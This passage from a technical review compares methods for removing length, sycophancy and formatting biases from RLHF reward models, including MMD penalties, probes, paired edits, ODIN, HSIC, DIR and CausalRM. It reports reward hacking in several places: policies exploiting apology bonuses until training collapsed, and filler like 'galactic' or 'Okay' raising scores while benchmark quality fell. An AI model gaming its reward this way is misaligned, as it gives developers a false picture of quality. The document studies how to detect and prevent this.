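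They also show that information can be hidden overall but still readable within each label. They used LEACE to remove information about whether the patient had a chest tube from the embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays, 3,196 of which showed a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of about 0.89. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the cleaned embeddings still revealed who had a tube. Comparing overall scores would miss this leak, because a classifier trained on the cleaned embeddings did worse than the diagnosis alone. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also finds that low overall leakage to a linear probe does not generally mean low leakage within each class.

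For a reward model, this means running the probe on all responses together and on chosen and rejected responses separately. As with the penalties, even a perfect score can fail one of these comparisons, depending on how Z became associated with the label.

A successful probe can also mislead, because it may use features correlated with the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that probes do this even in a setting designed to favour learning the concept alone. For example, a probe might predict length from the topic of the prompt, because essay questions get long answers. Leftover information does harm only if an output layer uses it, so a probe on the representation is most useful when a second output layer will share the features.

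### Editing only the bias feature

The most direct check is to change only the bias feature of a held-out response and compare the two scores. This requires no statistical assumption about how Z arose. The choice of summary matters because the average change can be zero even when every score changes. In the reversal and tone examples, lengthening a response raises half of the scores by 2 points and lowers the other half by 2.

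| Measure | Reversal example | Tone example |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the average scores of short and long responses | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal MMD² | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional MMD², for each label | 1.729 | 0 |
| Average change in score when length changes | 0 | 0 |
| Average size of the change, ignoring its sign | 2 | 2 |

Only the last measure detects both problems. Veitch and colleagues used such a measure, the average absolute change in predicted probability, alongside the share of labels that flipped. The bold and list tests of Li and colleagues count how often the reward model prefers the formatted version of a response to the plain version, and treat 50% as ideal. A model that strongly favours bold type in half of the responses and strongly dislikes it in the other half would also get 50%.

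A test that edits only one side of each pair can hide a bias against the feature. For their sycophancy test, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the rejected responses of a clean evaluation set and measured how often the reward model still preferred the chosen response. They trained ordinary reward models on data in which 80% of the pairs contained the phrase. When the phrase was in the chosen response in 70% of those pairs, adding it to the rejected test responses cut accuracy from 86.4% to 79.7%. When it was in the chosen response in only 30% of them, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 90.7%, because the model had learned to penalise the phrase. A second test that added the phrase only to the chosen responses would have exposed this bias.

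Some features are hard to edit in isolation. For example, a language model asked to lengthen an answer may also change its quality by adding facts or mistakes. Raters can judge both versions, and only the pairs they consider equally good can be kept, but this limits the test to edits that someone has thought of. A model that gives every response the same score passes any such test, so accuracy on unedited pairs must also be reported. Strong penalties risk producing such a model. In an experiment on sentence pairs, Veitch and colleagues found that too much regularisation made the classifier predict the same label for every input.

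### Average scores by length

Researchers commonly sort responses into bins by length and plot the average score in each. Li and colleagues did this on RM-Bench. Their debiasing method lowered the correlation between length and score from 0.533 for the ordinary reward model to 0.468, the lowest of the methods they compared. Length accounted for 28% of the variance in score before debiasing and 22% after.

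The plot is easy to make and read, but nobody knows what it should look like for an unbiased model. If longer answers are better on average, an unbiased model's scores rise with length, and a flat line would indicate a bias against long answers. Plotting only answers of known and equal quality, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems, removes much of this ambiguity.

A biased model can also produce a flat line. Averages do not reflect differences in spread, and they are flat in both the reversal and the tone example. Prompt offsets can flatten the line too, unless one compares only responses to the same prompt.

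### What the policy writes

The last check is to train a policy on the reward model and measure how often the bias feature appears in its responses, as Wang and colleagues did for sycophancy. This check is sensitive because policy training amplifies small gaps. If the policy has reached the optimum and responses with and without the feature would otherwise score alike, the bonus for the feature equals β times the change in its log-odds. At β = 0.1, a rise from 10% to 20% of responses implies a bonus of 0.08. Detecting a gap that small directly in the reward scores would take about 2,400 responses per group, assuming a standard deviation of 1 and 80% power.

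This check can also detect biases that cancel out in the preference data. In the tone example, confident and cautious responses are equally common in the data, so short and long responses have the same average score. If the policy words 90% of its responses confidently, its short responses score 1.6 points more on average than its long ones, and training favours short responses. A developer can look for such gaps by repeating the permutation test and the paired edits on samples from the policy at several points in training.

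As the sycophancy and concept-word results showed, the frequency of the feature is informative only alongside the reference model's frequency and a measure of quality. Li and colleagues reported both length and quality for policies trained from Llama 3.1 8B. Responses from the policy trained with their debiased model averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline, and a language model acting as judge preferred them in 54.3% of comparisons. The average length can look reasonable even when answers are too long for easy questions and too short for hard ones, so the comparison should also be made separately for each type of prompt.

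## The cost of independence and the effect of changed data

If long answers are better than short ones, a reward model whose scores are exactly independent of length will misjudge some answers. Training enforces independence only on the preference data, and the policy soon writes responses unlike the ones in that data, so the scores may depend on length again.

### When length really predicts quality

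Suppose 70% of long answers and 40% of short ones are good, and the model approves answers that score above a threshold. If long and short answers have the same distribution of scores, the model approves the same share a of both groups at any threshold.

The model makes an error when it approves a bad answer or turns down a good one. In either group, the share approved minus the share good equals the share of wrongly approved answers minus the share of wrongly turned-down ones. The error rate is the sum of those two shares, so it cannot be smaller than the gap between the share approved and the share good. The error rate is therefore at least |0.7 − a| for long answers and |a − 0.4| for short ones, and

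|0.7 − a| + |a − 0.4| ≥ 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

At a = 0.4, the model can judge every short answer correctly but must reject 30 good answers out of every 100 long ones. At a = 0.55, it can have a 15% error rate in each group. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) gives the same bound for classifiers that must approve equal shares of two demographic groups. By the same argument, if the penalty works only partly and the approved shares still differ by 0.1, the two error rates sum to at least 0.2.

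The marginal penalty penalises even a perfect score if the distribution of quality differs between long and short answers. The conditional penalty avoids this if the labels record quality exactly, because a perfect score then has the same distribution for long and short answers within each label.

Policy training compares only answers to the same prompt, so a threshold shared by all prompts overstates the harm. Some harm remains within prompts. Suppose each prompt has one long and one short answer, with the same shares of good answers as before, and the quality of one answer is independent of the other's. The long answer is better in 42% of pairs, the short one is better in 12%, and the two are equally good in 46%. A marginal penalty on the score differences requires the gap between long and short to be symmetric around zero. The model can still give the better answer a one-point lead in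 every unequal pair, but it then has to favour the short answer in some of the equal pairs, for example by one point in 30 out of every 46. The penalty would thus create a bias against length in pairs where length should not matter.

### A bound for whole representations

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a more general bound. Their setting has two groups of inputs, a representation computed from each input, and a classifier that predicts a binary label from the representation. If ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates in the two groups, then

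ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_H)².

Here d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two groups' label distributions, and d_H is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions of their representations. This distance is the square root of the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their equal mixture, and it lies between 0 and 1 when logarithms are to base 2. The theorem assumes that the label is a fixed function of the input, that the classifier's only input is the representation, and that d_Y is at least as large as d_H.

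The proof uses the triangle inequality to bound d_Y by the distance from labels to predictions in the first group, plus the distance between the two groups' predictions, plus the distance from predictions to labels in the second group. The middle distance is at most d_H, because computing a prediction from a representation cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The other two are at most √ε₁ and √ε₂, so √ε₁ + √ε₂ ≥ d_Y − d_H. Squaring both sides gives the bound, since (√ε₁ + √ε₂)² is at most 2(ε₁ + ε₂).

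For shares of 70% and 40%, d_Y is 0.258, so perfectly matched representations imply errors that sum to at least 0.033. This is about a ninth of the simple bound of 0.3, but it has the advantage of working directly from the distance between representations, even when the match is imperfect. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) uses this bound to argue that methods combining invariant representations with low error in one group are "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) derives a similar trade-off for demographic groups, but also shows that an invariant representation leads to similar error rates in both groups if their best decision rules are close.

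Making the two groups' distributions match can cause errors even when both groups have the same share of good answers. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the first group is spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2, and the second is spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is always right. Suppose the representation adds 1 to the first group and subtracts 1 from the second. Both groups are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the distance between their distributions is zero by any measure. But every point now has opposite labels in the two groups, so any classifier's error rates on the two groups sum to 1. The bound is 0 here because half of each group has label 1.

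Another experiment trained digit classifiers to work on a new set of images. A second network was trained to distinguish the original images from the new ones using the classifier's features, while the classifier was trained to make them harder to distinguish. Accuracy on the new images rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the original images kept improving. The theory predicts such a decline because the proportions of the ten digits differed between the two sets.

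A reward model has an advantage over these classifiers, which had no labels for the new images, because its preference data include labels for both long and short answers. It loses this advantage only on responses that no labeller has seen.

### Responses the labels do not cover

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give an example of how matching distributions can fail on unlabelled data. Their inputs have two coordinates, and the label is 1 when the second is positive. The coordinates always have opposite signs in the labelled data and the same sign in the unlabelled data. Keeping only the second coordinate matches the distributions and allows perfect predictions on both datasets. Keeping only the first also matches the distributions and gives no errors on the labelled data, but it gets every unlabelled example wrong.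 The training objective is zero in both cases, so minimising it does not favour the correct representation.

For a reward model, the first coordinate could be a confident tone and the second correctness. If every correct answer in the preference data is cautious and every wrong one confident, a model that rewards only caution fits the labels. It fails completely on a policy that states correct answers confidently and hedges its wrong ones.

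The underlying problem is missing support, meaning that one group contains kinds of input the other lacks, and the MMD measures this poorly. Johansson and colleagues plot two problems, and the MMD is smaller in the one where the labelled data fail to cover the rest. The same can happen with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1. If one group scores 0 in 90% of cases and 3 in 10%, and the other has the proportions reversed, MMD² is 1.27 although both groups cover the same values. If one group always scores 0 and the other always scores 0.5, MMD² is only 0.24 although they share no values.

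The researchers also tested the opposite case, in which the labelled data cover everything and matching is unnecessary. They used digit images for both groups and removed more and more digits from the unlabelled one. An adversarial penalty like that of Zhao and colleagues made the classifier steadily worse as the proportions of digits in the two groups diverged. Retraining only the output layer with the missing labels restored most of the accuracy. The features still contained information about the digit, but the penalty had pushed images of different digits together.

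### Reading accuracy against the penalty weight

A constant score has an MMD of zero for every bias feature, so a large enough λ favours one. The sentence-pair classifier of Veitch and colleagues became constant in this way. It labelled MNLI pairs as contradiction, entailment or neutral, and its accuracy on the worst group was 0. A group here is one combination of label and bias feature.

Before that point, a fall in accuracy is ambiguous, because the penalty is supposed to remove a feature that predicts the labels. Suppose the phrase "Yes, you are right." points to the chosen response in 80% of pairs, while the content of the answers points to it in 70% and is equally strong evidence in every pair. An ordinary reward model prefers the response with the phrase whenever the content favours the other response.

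| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs with the same bias | Accuracy on pairs with the phrase placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, follows the phrase | 80% | 50% |
| Phrase removed, follows the content | 70% | 70% |
| Constant score | 50% | 50% |

On an ordinary held-out set, accuracy drops by ten points, to 70%, as λ rises, although the model has lost nothing the designer wanted. Only a drop below 70% means that it has. On the balanced set, accuracy rises, peaks and then falls, and the best λ is at the peak. A developer who has only the ordinary set cannot locate this peak, and choosing the λ with the highest accuracy on that set would mean using no penalty.

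Ranking accuracy also does not reflect the shrinking of scores described earlier, because shrinking leaves every comparison unchanged. Li and colleagues raise the related objection that Wang and colleagues' penalty may over-constrain the reward model and distort its signal. The conditional penalty's loss of accuracy on film reviews is consistent with this, but could also be due to noise.

### When the invariant predictor stays the best

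A model that ignores the bias feature should keep working if the association between the feature and the label changes after training. Veitch and colleagues made this precise in two theorems. They call two data sets causally compatible if they have the same causal graph and label proportions, and differ only in the distribution of a shared cause or in the rule that selects examples.

With squared error or cross-entropy loss, the invariant predictor with the lowest average loss on the training data is also the best invariant predictor on every causally compatible data set if one of three sets of conditions holds (Theorem 4.2).

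| How the data arose | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| Label causes text | none |
| Text causes label, selection but no confounding | purely spurious association |
| Text causes label, confounding but no selection | purely spurious association, and the shared cause adds to the effect of the Z-free part |

An invariant predictor can use only the Z-free part of the text, so the best one outputs the average label given that part. The theorem holds because this average does not change under a compatible shift. When the label causes the text, the average depends, by Bayes' rule, on the label proportions and the distribution of the Z-free part within each label, and a compatible shift changes neither. With additive confounding, the shared cause raises or lowers all predictions by the same amount, which the fixed label proportions determine. Without additivity, the Z-free part could relate to the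 label differently in each data set, and a predictor could not learn the new relation from the old data.

For preference data, this theorem covers changes in how common a phrase is among good answers, but not the change from biased labellers' judgements to true quality, because that alters how the text causes the label.

Theorem 4.2 compares invariant predictors only with one another. Theorem 4.4 also covers other predictors, and in general one of them does better in the worst compatible data set. Suppose the text consists of a single signal that is present only when the label is 1 and Z is 1. For a reward model, this could be a full derivation that only correct answers contain and only long answers have room for. An answer with the derivation is correct in every compatible data set, but an invariant model has to ignore the derivation because shortening the answer would delete it. If correct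 and wrong, long and short answers are all equally common, the invariant model can do no better than a constant, with a loss of 0.693. A model that is certain the answer is correct when it contains a derivation, and otherwise outputs the same constant, has a loss of 0.520.

The invariant predictor has the best worst-case performance if the association is purely spurious and every value of Z occurs with more than one label. Any predictor that gains from Z does so on certain combinations of Z and label. The proof constructs a compatible data set that pairs the same values of Z with the opposite labels, and on it the predictor does worse than the invariant one.

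### The shift experiments of 2021

Veitch and colleagues tested these predictions with BERT on the Amazon reviews described earlier. Sentiment agreed with the label in 30% of the training reviews, and the researchers varied this share in the test sets. Ordinary classifiers lost accuracy quickly as the share rose, and on the helpfulness data they did worse than chance when it reached 80%. Classifiers with the penalty that matched the causal structure did better on the changed data but somewhat worse on data like the training set, which is expected because they no longer used a shortcut that helped there.

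In MNLI, a negation such as "not" in the second sentence makes the label "contradiction" much more likely. The annotators wrote their sentences to fit a given label, so the label causes the text, and in theory the conditional penalty is the better choice. That penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst group and slightly lowered overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did no better than ordinary training.

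### Mixed results against ordinary training

Earlier research on image classifiers had produced a less favourable comparison. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) trained 45,900 networks on seven data sets, each with images from several sources, such as photographs and sketches. They held out one source at a time for testing. Their MMD method matched features across the remaining sources. The table gives its average accuracy on the held-out source for three ways of choosing λ and the other settings.

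| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | MMD penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training sources | 67.0% | 66.8% |
| One training source at a time | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Images from the test source | 68.9% | 69.4% |

None of the eight special methods beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three rules for choosing settings. The choice of settings mattered more than the choice of method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore treat a method as incomplete until it comes with a rule for choosing its settings. The published reward-model penalty does not meet this standard. The comparison does not test that penalty directly, because the researchers matched image sources, not the values of a known bias feature.

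Later work suggests two reasons for the weak results. One is the choice of what to match. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) found that using the MMD to match the distribution of losses across sources worked better than matching representations, and was easier to optimise. A loss, like a reward score, is a single number per example, so this fits the earlier argument for penalising the score.

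No single independence condition suits every kind of data. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) prove that for any fixed independence condition, even with a single bias feature, there is a data set on which enforcing it prevents the model from reaching the best stable predictor. They then trained classifiers on photographs of toys in which they had made the lighting correlate with the type of toy, and used the penalty to apply four different conditions.

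| Features independent of lighting | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each image source | 76.2% |
| Within each label | 79.7% |
| Within each label and source | 85.4% |

The last condition is the correct one, because the toys differed between sources. With a wrong condition, accuracy fell below 40% as λ increased. For preference data, the prompt or the language model that wrote the answers may correspond to the image source. Kaur and colleagues also found that penalising the model's output scores worked better than penalising its features.

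Their comparison with standard methods is harder to interpret. On digits whose colour correlated with the label, their method reached 70.4% and an ordinary MMD penalty reached 29.7%. However, their method used the colours, while the ordinary one matched only image sources. They also chose the settings using data that resembled the test set, and a developer would not have such data.

On digits that were both coloured and rotated, Kaur and colleagues' method reached 54.1% accuracy, well below its result on colour alone, while every standard method stayed below 50%. A developer who wants to remove length, flattery and formatting bias together would need a separate penalty for each, with its own independence condition. Kaur and colleagues show that the right condition generally cannot be determined from the data alone.

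### The policy as a source of new data

All these experiments used fixed test data, but a policy changes its own data as it trains, shifting toward outputs that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a good fit to the preference data does not guarantee a good fit on the distribution that the policy produces.

The MMD is especially weak here because it averages over responses, while policy optimisation favours rare responses with high scores. Suppose 0.1% of long responses contain an odd phrase that raises their score by 1. If the distributions otherwise match, the phrase makes MMD² at most 0.000002, which is too small to detect in any batch. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the phrase by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so if the reference model uses it in 0.1% of its responses, the best policy uses it in 96%.

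Wang and colleagues trained their length policies with PPO for one epoch and compared only the finished policies, so their results do not show whether the penalty would still work under longer training. Evidence on other debiased reward models is mixed. Yang and colleagues tracked policy quality throughout PPO on mathematics problems, where correct answers provide an independent check. One of their baselines, InfoRM, compresses the representation to discard information irrelevant to preferences. It was almost as accurate as an ordinary reward model on held-out pairs (66.1% against 67.9%), but its policy solved only 48.0% of the problems, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary model's policy and 66.9% before PPO. Its predicted reward also diverged sharply from the share of correct answers.

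The paper's own method, which separates causal from non-causal features, kept the two together and reached 74.0%. InfoRM did not fail in the same way on open-ended dialogue, where the policy trained with the new method won 45.5% of comparisons against InfoRM's policy and 54.8% against the ordinary model's. A debiased model can thus work well on one kind of task and collapse on another, with little sign of the problem in held-out accuracy.

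One option is to keep the policy close to data on which the reward model is reliable. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) does this by penalising responses whose features drift from those of the initial model. Another would be to compute the marginal MMD penalty on the policy's latest responses and update the reward model between rounds of policy training. The penalty needs only scores and values of Z, so this would not require new preference labels. None of these papers tests this approach, and it would work only if quality did not depend on Z in the new responses.

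### Pressure that moves to another feature

Even a penalty that remains effective throughout training constrains only the features the designer lists. Lamparth and colleagues showed the consequence using a direct length deduction instead of an MMD penalty. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO on the scores of a strong reward model, minus 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds per setting. The deduction shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the deduction, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the deduction caused the shift.

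Correlation alone can produce part of such a shift. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are long, and that 70% of the long answers and 30% of the short ones contain a hedge. A length deduction that makes nearly every answer short lowers the share of hedged answers from 50% to about 30%, even if hedging does not affect the reward. An MMD penalty that removed only an undeserved length bonus would leave the share at 50%. But when long answers are better, the marginal penalty overcorrects and acts as a length deduction, so enforcing independence can itself cause the shift.

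Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test distribution can distinguish successful removal of a bias from displacement or overcorrection, even with access to the true reward. They reviewed 30 published methods for removing bias and found none that reported the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend testing each method with at least two reference policies, obtained either by training or by picking the highest-scoring of several samples, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness.

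Such a list still depends on someone guessing what to measure. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained policies for counselling and story writing on ordinary reward models. The reward scores kept rising, but the counselling benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the writing benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

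The researchers then retrained the reward model on the bad habits they had found, but this did not prevent reward hacking. Their experiment is the closest available test of what happens after a designer corrects for every known bias. It did not use an MMD penalty, but such a penalty also covers only known habits, because it needs a value of Z for each response, and the designer must identify a habit before assigning those values.

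## Other ways to remove a bias feature

Several alternatives to the MMD penalty also need a value of Z for every training response, but measure dependence differently. Others don't require the designer to name a feature, which could help with biases that nobody has listed. Only one of the papers below tested its method directly against the MMD penalty, and its authors ran both methods themselves.

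### Removing the correlation with length

The simplest dependence penalty uses the Pearson correlation. In *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the reward model has two output layers on the same representation, one for quality and one for length, with scores r_Q and r_L. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum of the two scores. A second term,

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation over the batch, pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with length and the length score towards a correlation of 1. A third term pushes the weights of the two layers to be orthogonal. After training, the developer discards the length score and trains the policy on r_Q alone.

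This design has two advantages over an MMD penalty. The length layer can account for the effect of length on the labels, so the preference loss does not conflict with the penalty. A correlation stays the same when all the scores shrink by the same factor, so the model cannot lower the penalty by compressing them.

However, a correlation only measures linear dependence. For a two-valued Z, zero correlation means that the two groups have equal average scores, which is all an MMD with a linear kernel enforces. A correlation penalty would therefore miss the earlier case of short answers that score 0 and long ones that score −1 or +1.

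Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained a reward model from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on 22,065 preference pairs. Although their penalty targets only linear correlation, the rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.422 to 0.008. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

Within pairs, however, the model still tended to prefer the longer response. It was right in 82.4% of the pairs whose chosen response was longer and in 45.4% of the pairs whose rejected response was longer. The chosen response was longer in 66% of pairs, so the model must have preferred the longer response in about 73% of all pairs (0.66 × 0.824 + 0.34 × 0.546), compared with 78% for the ordinary model. This may be partly because longer responses were often better. But the correlation pools scores from different prompts, so prompt offsets can mask a length bonus in the correlation,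 as they can in the MMD.

With GPT-4 as judge, policies trained on the quality score beat those trained on an ordinary reward model at every average length from 210 tokens upwards, even though the researchers had tuned the ordinary runs more heavily and given them a length penalty. Eight students who compared responses of similar length also preferred the policies trained on the quality score. Wang and colleagues later used the same win score and the same plots of score against length.

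### A kernel penalty without bins

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extends the MMD to a continuous Z. It is the squared MMD between two sets of pairs: the real pairs of score and length, and pairs made by shuffling the lengths. With a kernel k on scores and a kernel l on lengths, it equals

HSIC = E k(s, s′) l(z, z′) + E k(s, s′) · E l(z, z′) − 2 E k(s, s′) l(z, z″),

where (s, z) and (s′, z′) are the scores and lengths of two independent responses and z″ is the length of a third. If both kernels are characteristic, as Gaussian kernels are, HSIC is zero only when score and length are independent.

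The binned MMD penalty is a special case of the HSIC penalty. If the length kernel l is 1 for two lengths in the same bin and 0 otherwise, and the M bins are equally full, the sum of MMD² over all pairs of bins is M³ times the HSIC. Binning thus uses a crude kernel on length, so the penalty ignores how far apart two bins are. A Gaussian kernel on length has no bin boundaries and accounts for the distance between lengths.

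HSIC also makes better use of a small batch than the binned penalty. For 256 responses whose scores and lengths are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and a bandwidth of 1 for both kernels, a correlation of 0.533 gives an HSIC of 0.0125. This is about 31 times the batch noise of the unbiased estimate (0.0004), whereas the ratio for the penalty with 30 bins is about 7. At a correlation of 0.1, the HSIC is about as large as its noise, while the binned penalty's signal is about a fifth of its noise. These figures somewhat overstate HSIC's advantage, since real lengths have a long tail and a developer would probably have to take their logarithm first.

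This form of HSIC replaces only the marginal penalty. Quinzan and colleagues (2022) trained counterfactually invariant predictors with a conditional version, which measures the dependence that remains when other variables are held fixed. Those variables can also be continuous, so a designer with quality ratings could hold the rating fixed instead of splitting the batch into chosen and rejected responses. Li and colleagues and Yang and colleagues did not include either version in their reward-model comparisons.

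### A classifier in place of the kernel

Li and colleagues base their method, DIR, on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero only when the two are independent. DIR maximises

I(predicted preference; prompt and responses) − λ · I(predicted preference; b),

where b is a label for the bias feature. Computing either term exactly is intractable, so DIR replaces each with a bound. For the first term, this gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For the second, DIR uses the fact that a prediction cannot contain more information about b than the representation it comes from. A small classifier q learns to predict b from the representation H, and the penalty is

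E log q(b | H) − E log q(b′ | H),

where b′ is the label of a randomly chosen pair. For example, if the two labels are equally common and the classifier is 90% sure of its answers and right 90% of the time, the penalty is 0.88, while the true mutual information is 0.37. Both are zero when the classifier can only guess. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model to lower the penalty. Information that the classifier cannot read escapes the penalty, just as it can escape a probe.

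For length, b records only whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, because an exact token count is hard to predict from the representation. H is the representation of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Like the penalty on score differences suggested earlier, comparing the two responses in a pair prevents prompt offsets from hiding a length bonus, as they can with ODIN and the published MMD penalty.

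DIR always subtracts the rejected response from the chosen one. This holds the label fixed, so DIR makes the same error as the conditional penalty when labellers are biased. Suppose each pair has one long and one short answer of different quality, and labellers favour length as strongly as they favoured the phrase in case B. A true reward then has an average winning margin of 0.38 when the long answer wins and 0.71 when the short one does. Making these averages equal requires adding a bonus of 0.165 to long answers, the same size as in case B. DIR also has no effect if the chosen response always has the bias feature, because b is then constant and the penalty is zero, however strong the bias.

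On the test that added the phrase to rejected responses, the ordinary model's score fell to 79.7%, while DIR scored 86.2%. On the data with planted formatting bias, DIR reduced the preference for bold type to 51.2% and for lists to 52.0%, about as well as deleting the faulty pairs. Deleting the pairs lowered accuracy on all four subsets of a standard benchmark, while DIR raised it on three.

Li and colleagues also applied a sycophancy penalty and a length penalty at once, each with its own classifier. With the phrase in 40% of the training pairs, the accuracy under attack was 82.6% for the ordinary model, 88.6% with the sycophancy penalty alone and 84.4% with both penalties. The correlation between score and length was 0.481 for the ordinary model, 0.424 with the length penalty alone and 0.445 with both. Each penalty was therefore less effective when combined with the other, but both biases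 were still smaller than in the ordinary model.

The penalty weight λ matters here too. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better answer is the plainer one, from 47.9% to 64.4%, but reduced accuracy on the easy part from 88.9% to 74.9%.

### Does the MMD penalty match chosen to rejected responses?

Li and colleagues motivate DIR partly by criticising the MMD penalty, but they misdescribe it. They write that it minimises the discrepancy "between the chosen and rejected distributions" and so risks collapsing the scores of groups that ought to differ. Neither of Wang and colleagues' penalties compares chosen with rejected responses. The marginal penalty compares bins of Z, and the conditional penalty compares bins of Z separately within the chosen responses and within the rejected ones.

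But the objection is partly right about the marginal penalty when Z closely follows the label. Suppose exactly one response in each pair has the bias feature, and a reward model scores every chosen response one point above every rejected one. The table gives the marginal MMD² for a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1.

| Pairs in which the chosen response has the feature | Marginal MMD² |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
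| 66% | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.79 |

In the last row, the group with the feature consists of all the chosen responses, and the penalty does exactly what Li and colleagues describe. At 80%, the share in the sycophancy experiment, the penalty is more than a third as large as in the last row. The conditional penalty is zero in every row, so the objection does not apply to it. Strong penalties and small bins can compress the scores under either version, but that depends on λ and the batch size, not on which groups the loss compares.

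Li and colleagues did not test their criticism. They left the causal reward model out of their sycophancy comparison because its code is not public.

### Splitting the representation in two

Yang and colleagues object that the MMD penalty and ODIN need a named bias feature, since designers can rarely anticipate every habit a policy will exploit. Their method, CausalRM, splits the representation into a "causal" vector of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" vector of 512. The score depends only on the causal vector. Four further terms shape the split:

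- A KL term for each vector penalises the information it carries.
- A reconstruction term requires the two vectors together to reproduce the original representation.
- An adversary tries to predict the preferred response from the non-causal vector. Training reverses the sign of its gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make this prediction impossible.

The adversary keeps information about the preference out of the non-causal vector, but it doesn't keep bias features out of the causal one. If the phrase "Yes, you are right." predicts the label 80% of the time, encoding it in the causal vector lowers the preference loss, while the adversary penalises encoding it in the non-causal vector. The method therefore treats whatever predicts the labels as causal, including the labellers' biases. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal vector can be recovered under certain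 conditions, but they acknowledge that recovering causal mechanisms from preference data alone is still an open problem in general.

The head-to-head comparison still favours CausalRM. The first two columns come from mathematics problems, where ODIN and the MMD penalty were given length as the feature to remove. The other two come from dialogue data in which "Sure, here is the response:" opened 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in training, but 30% of each in the test data. Familiar data come from the same source as the training data, and unfamiliar data from other benchmarks.

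| Reward model | Mathematics, familiar | Mathematics, unfamiliar | Planted prefix, familiar | Planted prefix, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | 68.8% | 83.2% | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | 69.3% | 83.6% | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |

The researchers also sorted correct solutions into length bins and measured how much the average score varied between bins. The standard deviation was 0.12 for ODIN, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.03 for CausalRM. Because all the solutions were correct, this is a fairly clean test of length bias.

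Yang and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and such comparisons tend to favour the researchers' own method. They do not report the kernel, bandwidth, λ or number of bins for the MMD penalty, or whether they used the marginal or the conditional version. The MMD penalty beats ODIN by at most 0.5 points, about as much as repeated runs of the ordinary model vary. CausalRM's lead on unfamiliar data is larger, at 2.0 and 3.3 points. The comparison covers only reward-model accuracy and sensitivity to length, so it does not show which method would produce the best policy.

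The table also reports a test of the MMD penalty by researchers other than its inventors. On familiar data, the planted prefix lowered the ordinary model's score by 11.4 points compared with training on clean data. The penalised model scored 7.9 points higher than the ordinary one, avoiding about two thirds of that loss.

The ablations suggest that much of CausalRM's improvement comes from compression. A version with a single compressed vector, no adversary and no reconstruction scored 66.8% on the familiar prefix test, 7.6 points above the ordinary model. Without the adversary, the full model scored 67.3%. Without either KL term, it scored 46.0%, worse than guessing.

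### Changing the preference pairs

Data can also discourage a reward model from using a feature. The method called RRM, from Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), re-pairs responses that already exist. It places a prompt's own response against responses to other prompts, with the prompt's own response as the winner. It also places two responses under a prompt that neither of them answers and labels the pair a tie. The loss for a tie,

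−½ log σ(g) − ½ log σ(−g),

is lowest when the score gap g is zero. Two responses to the wrong prompt can differ in length or formatting but not in how well they answer, so the ties teach the model to ignore such features. Yang and colleagues describe the target as context-free artifacts. Nobody has to name them.

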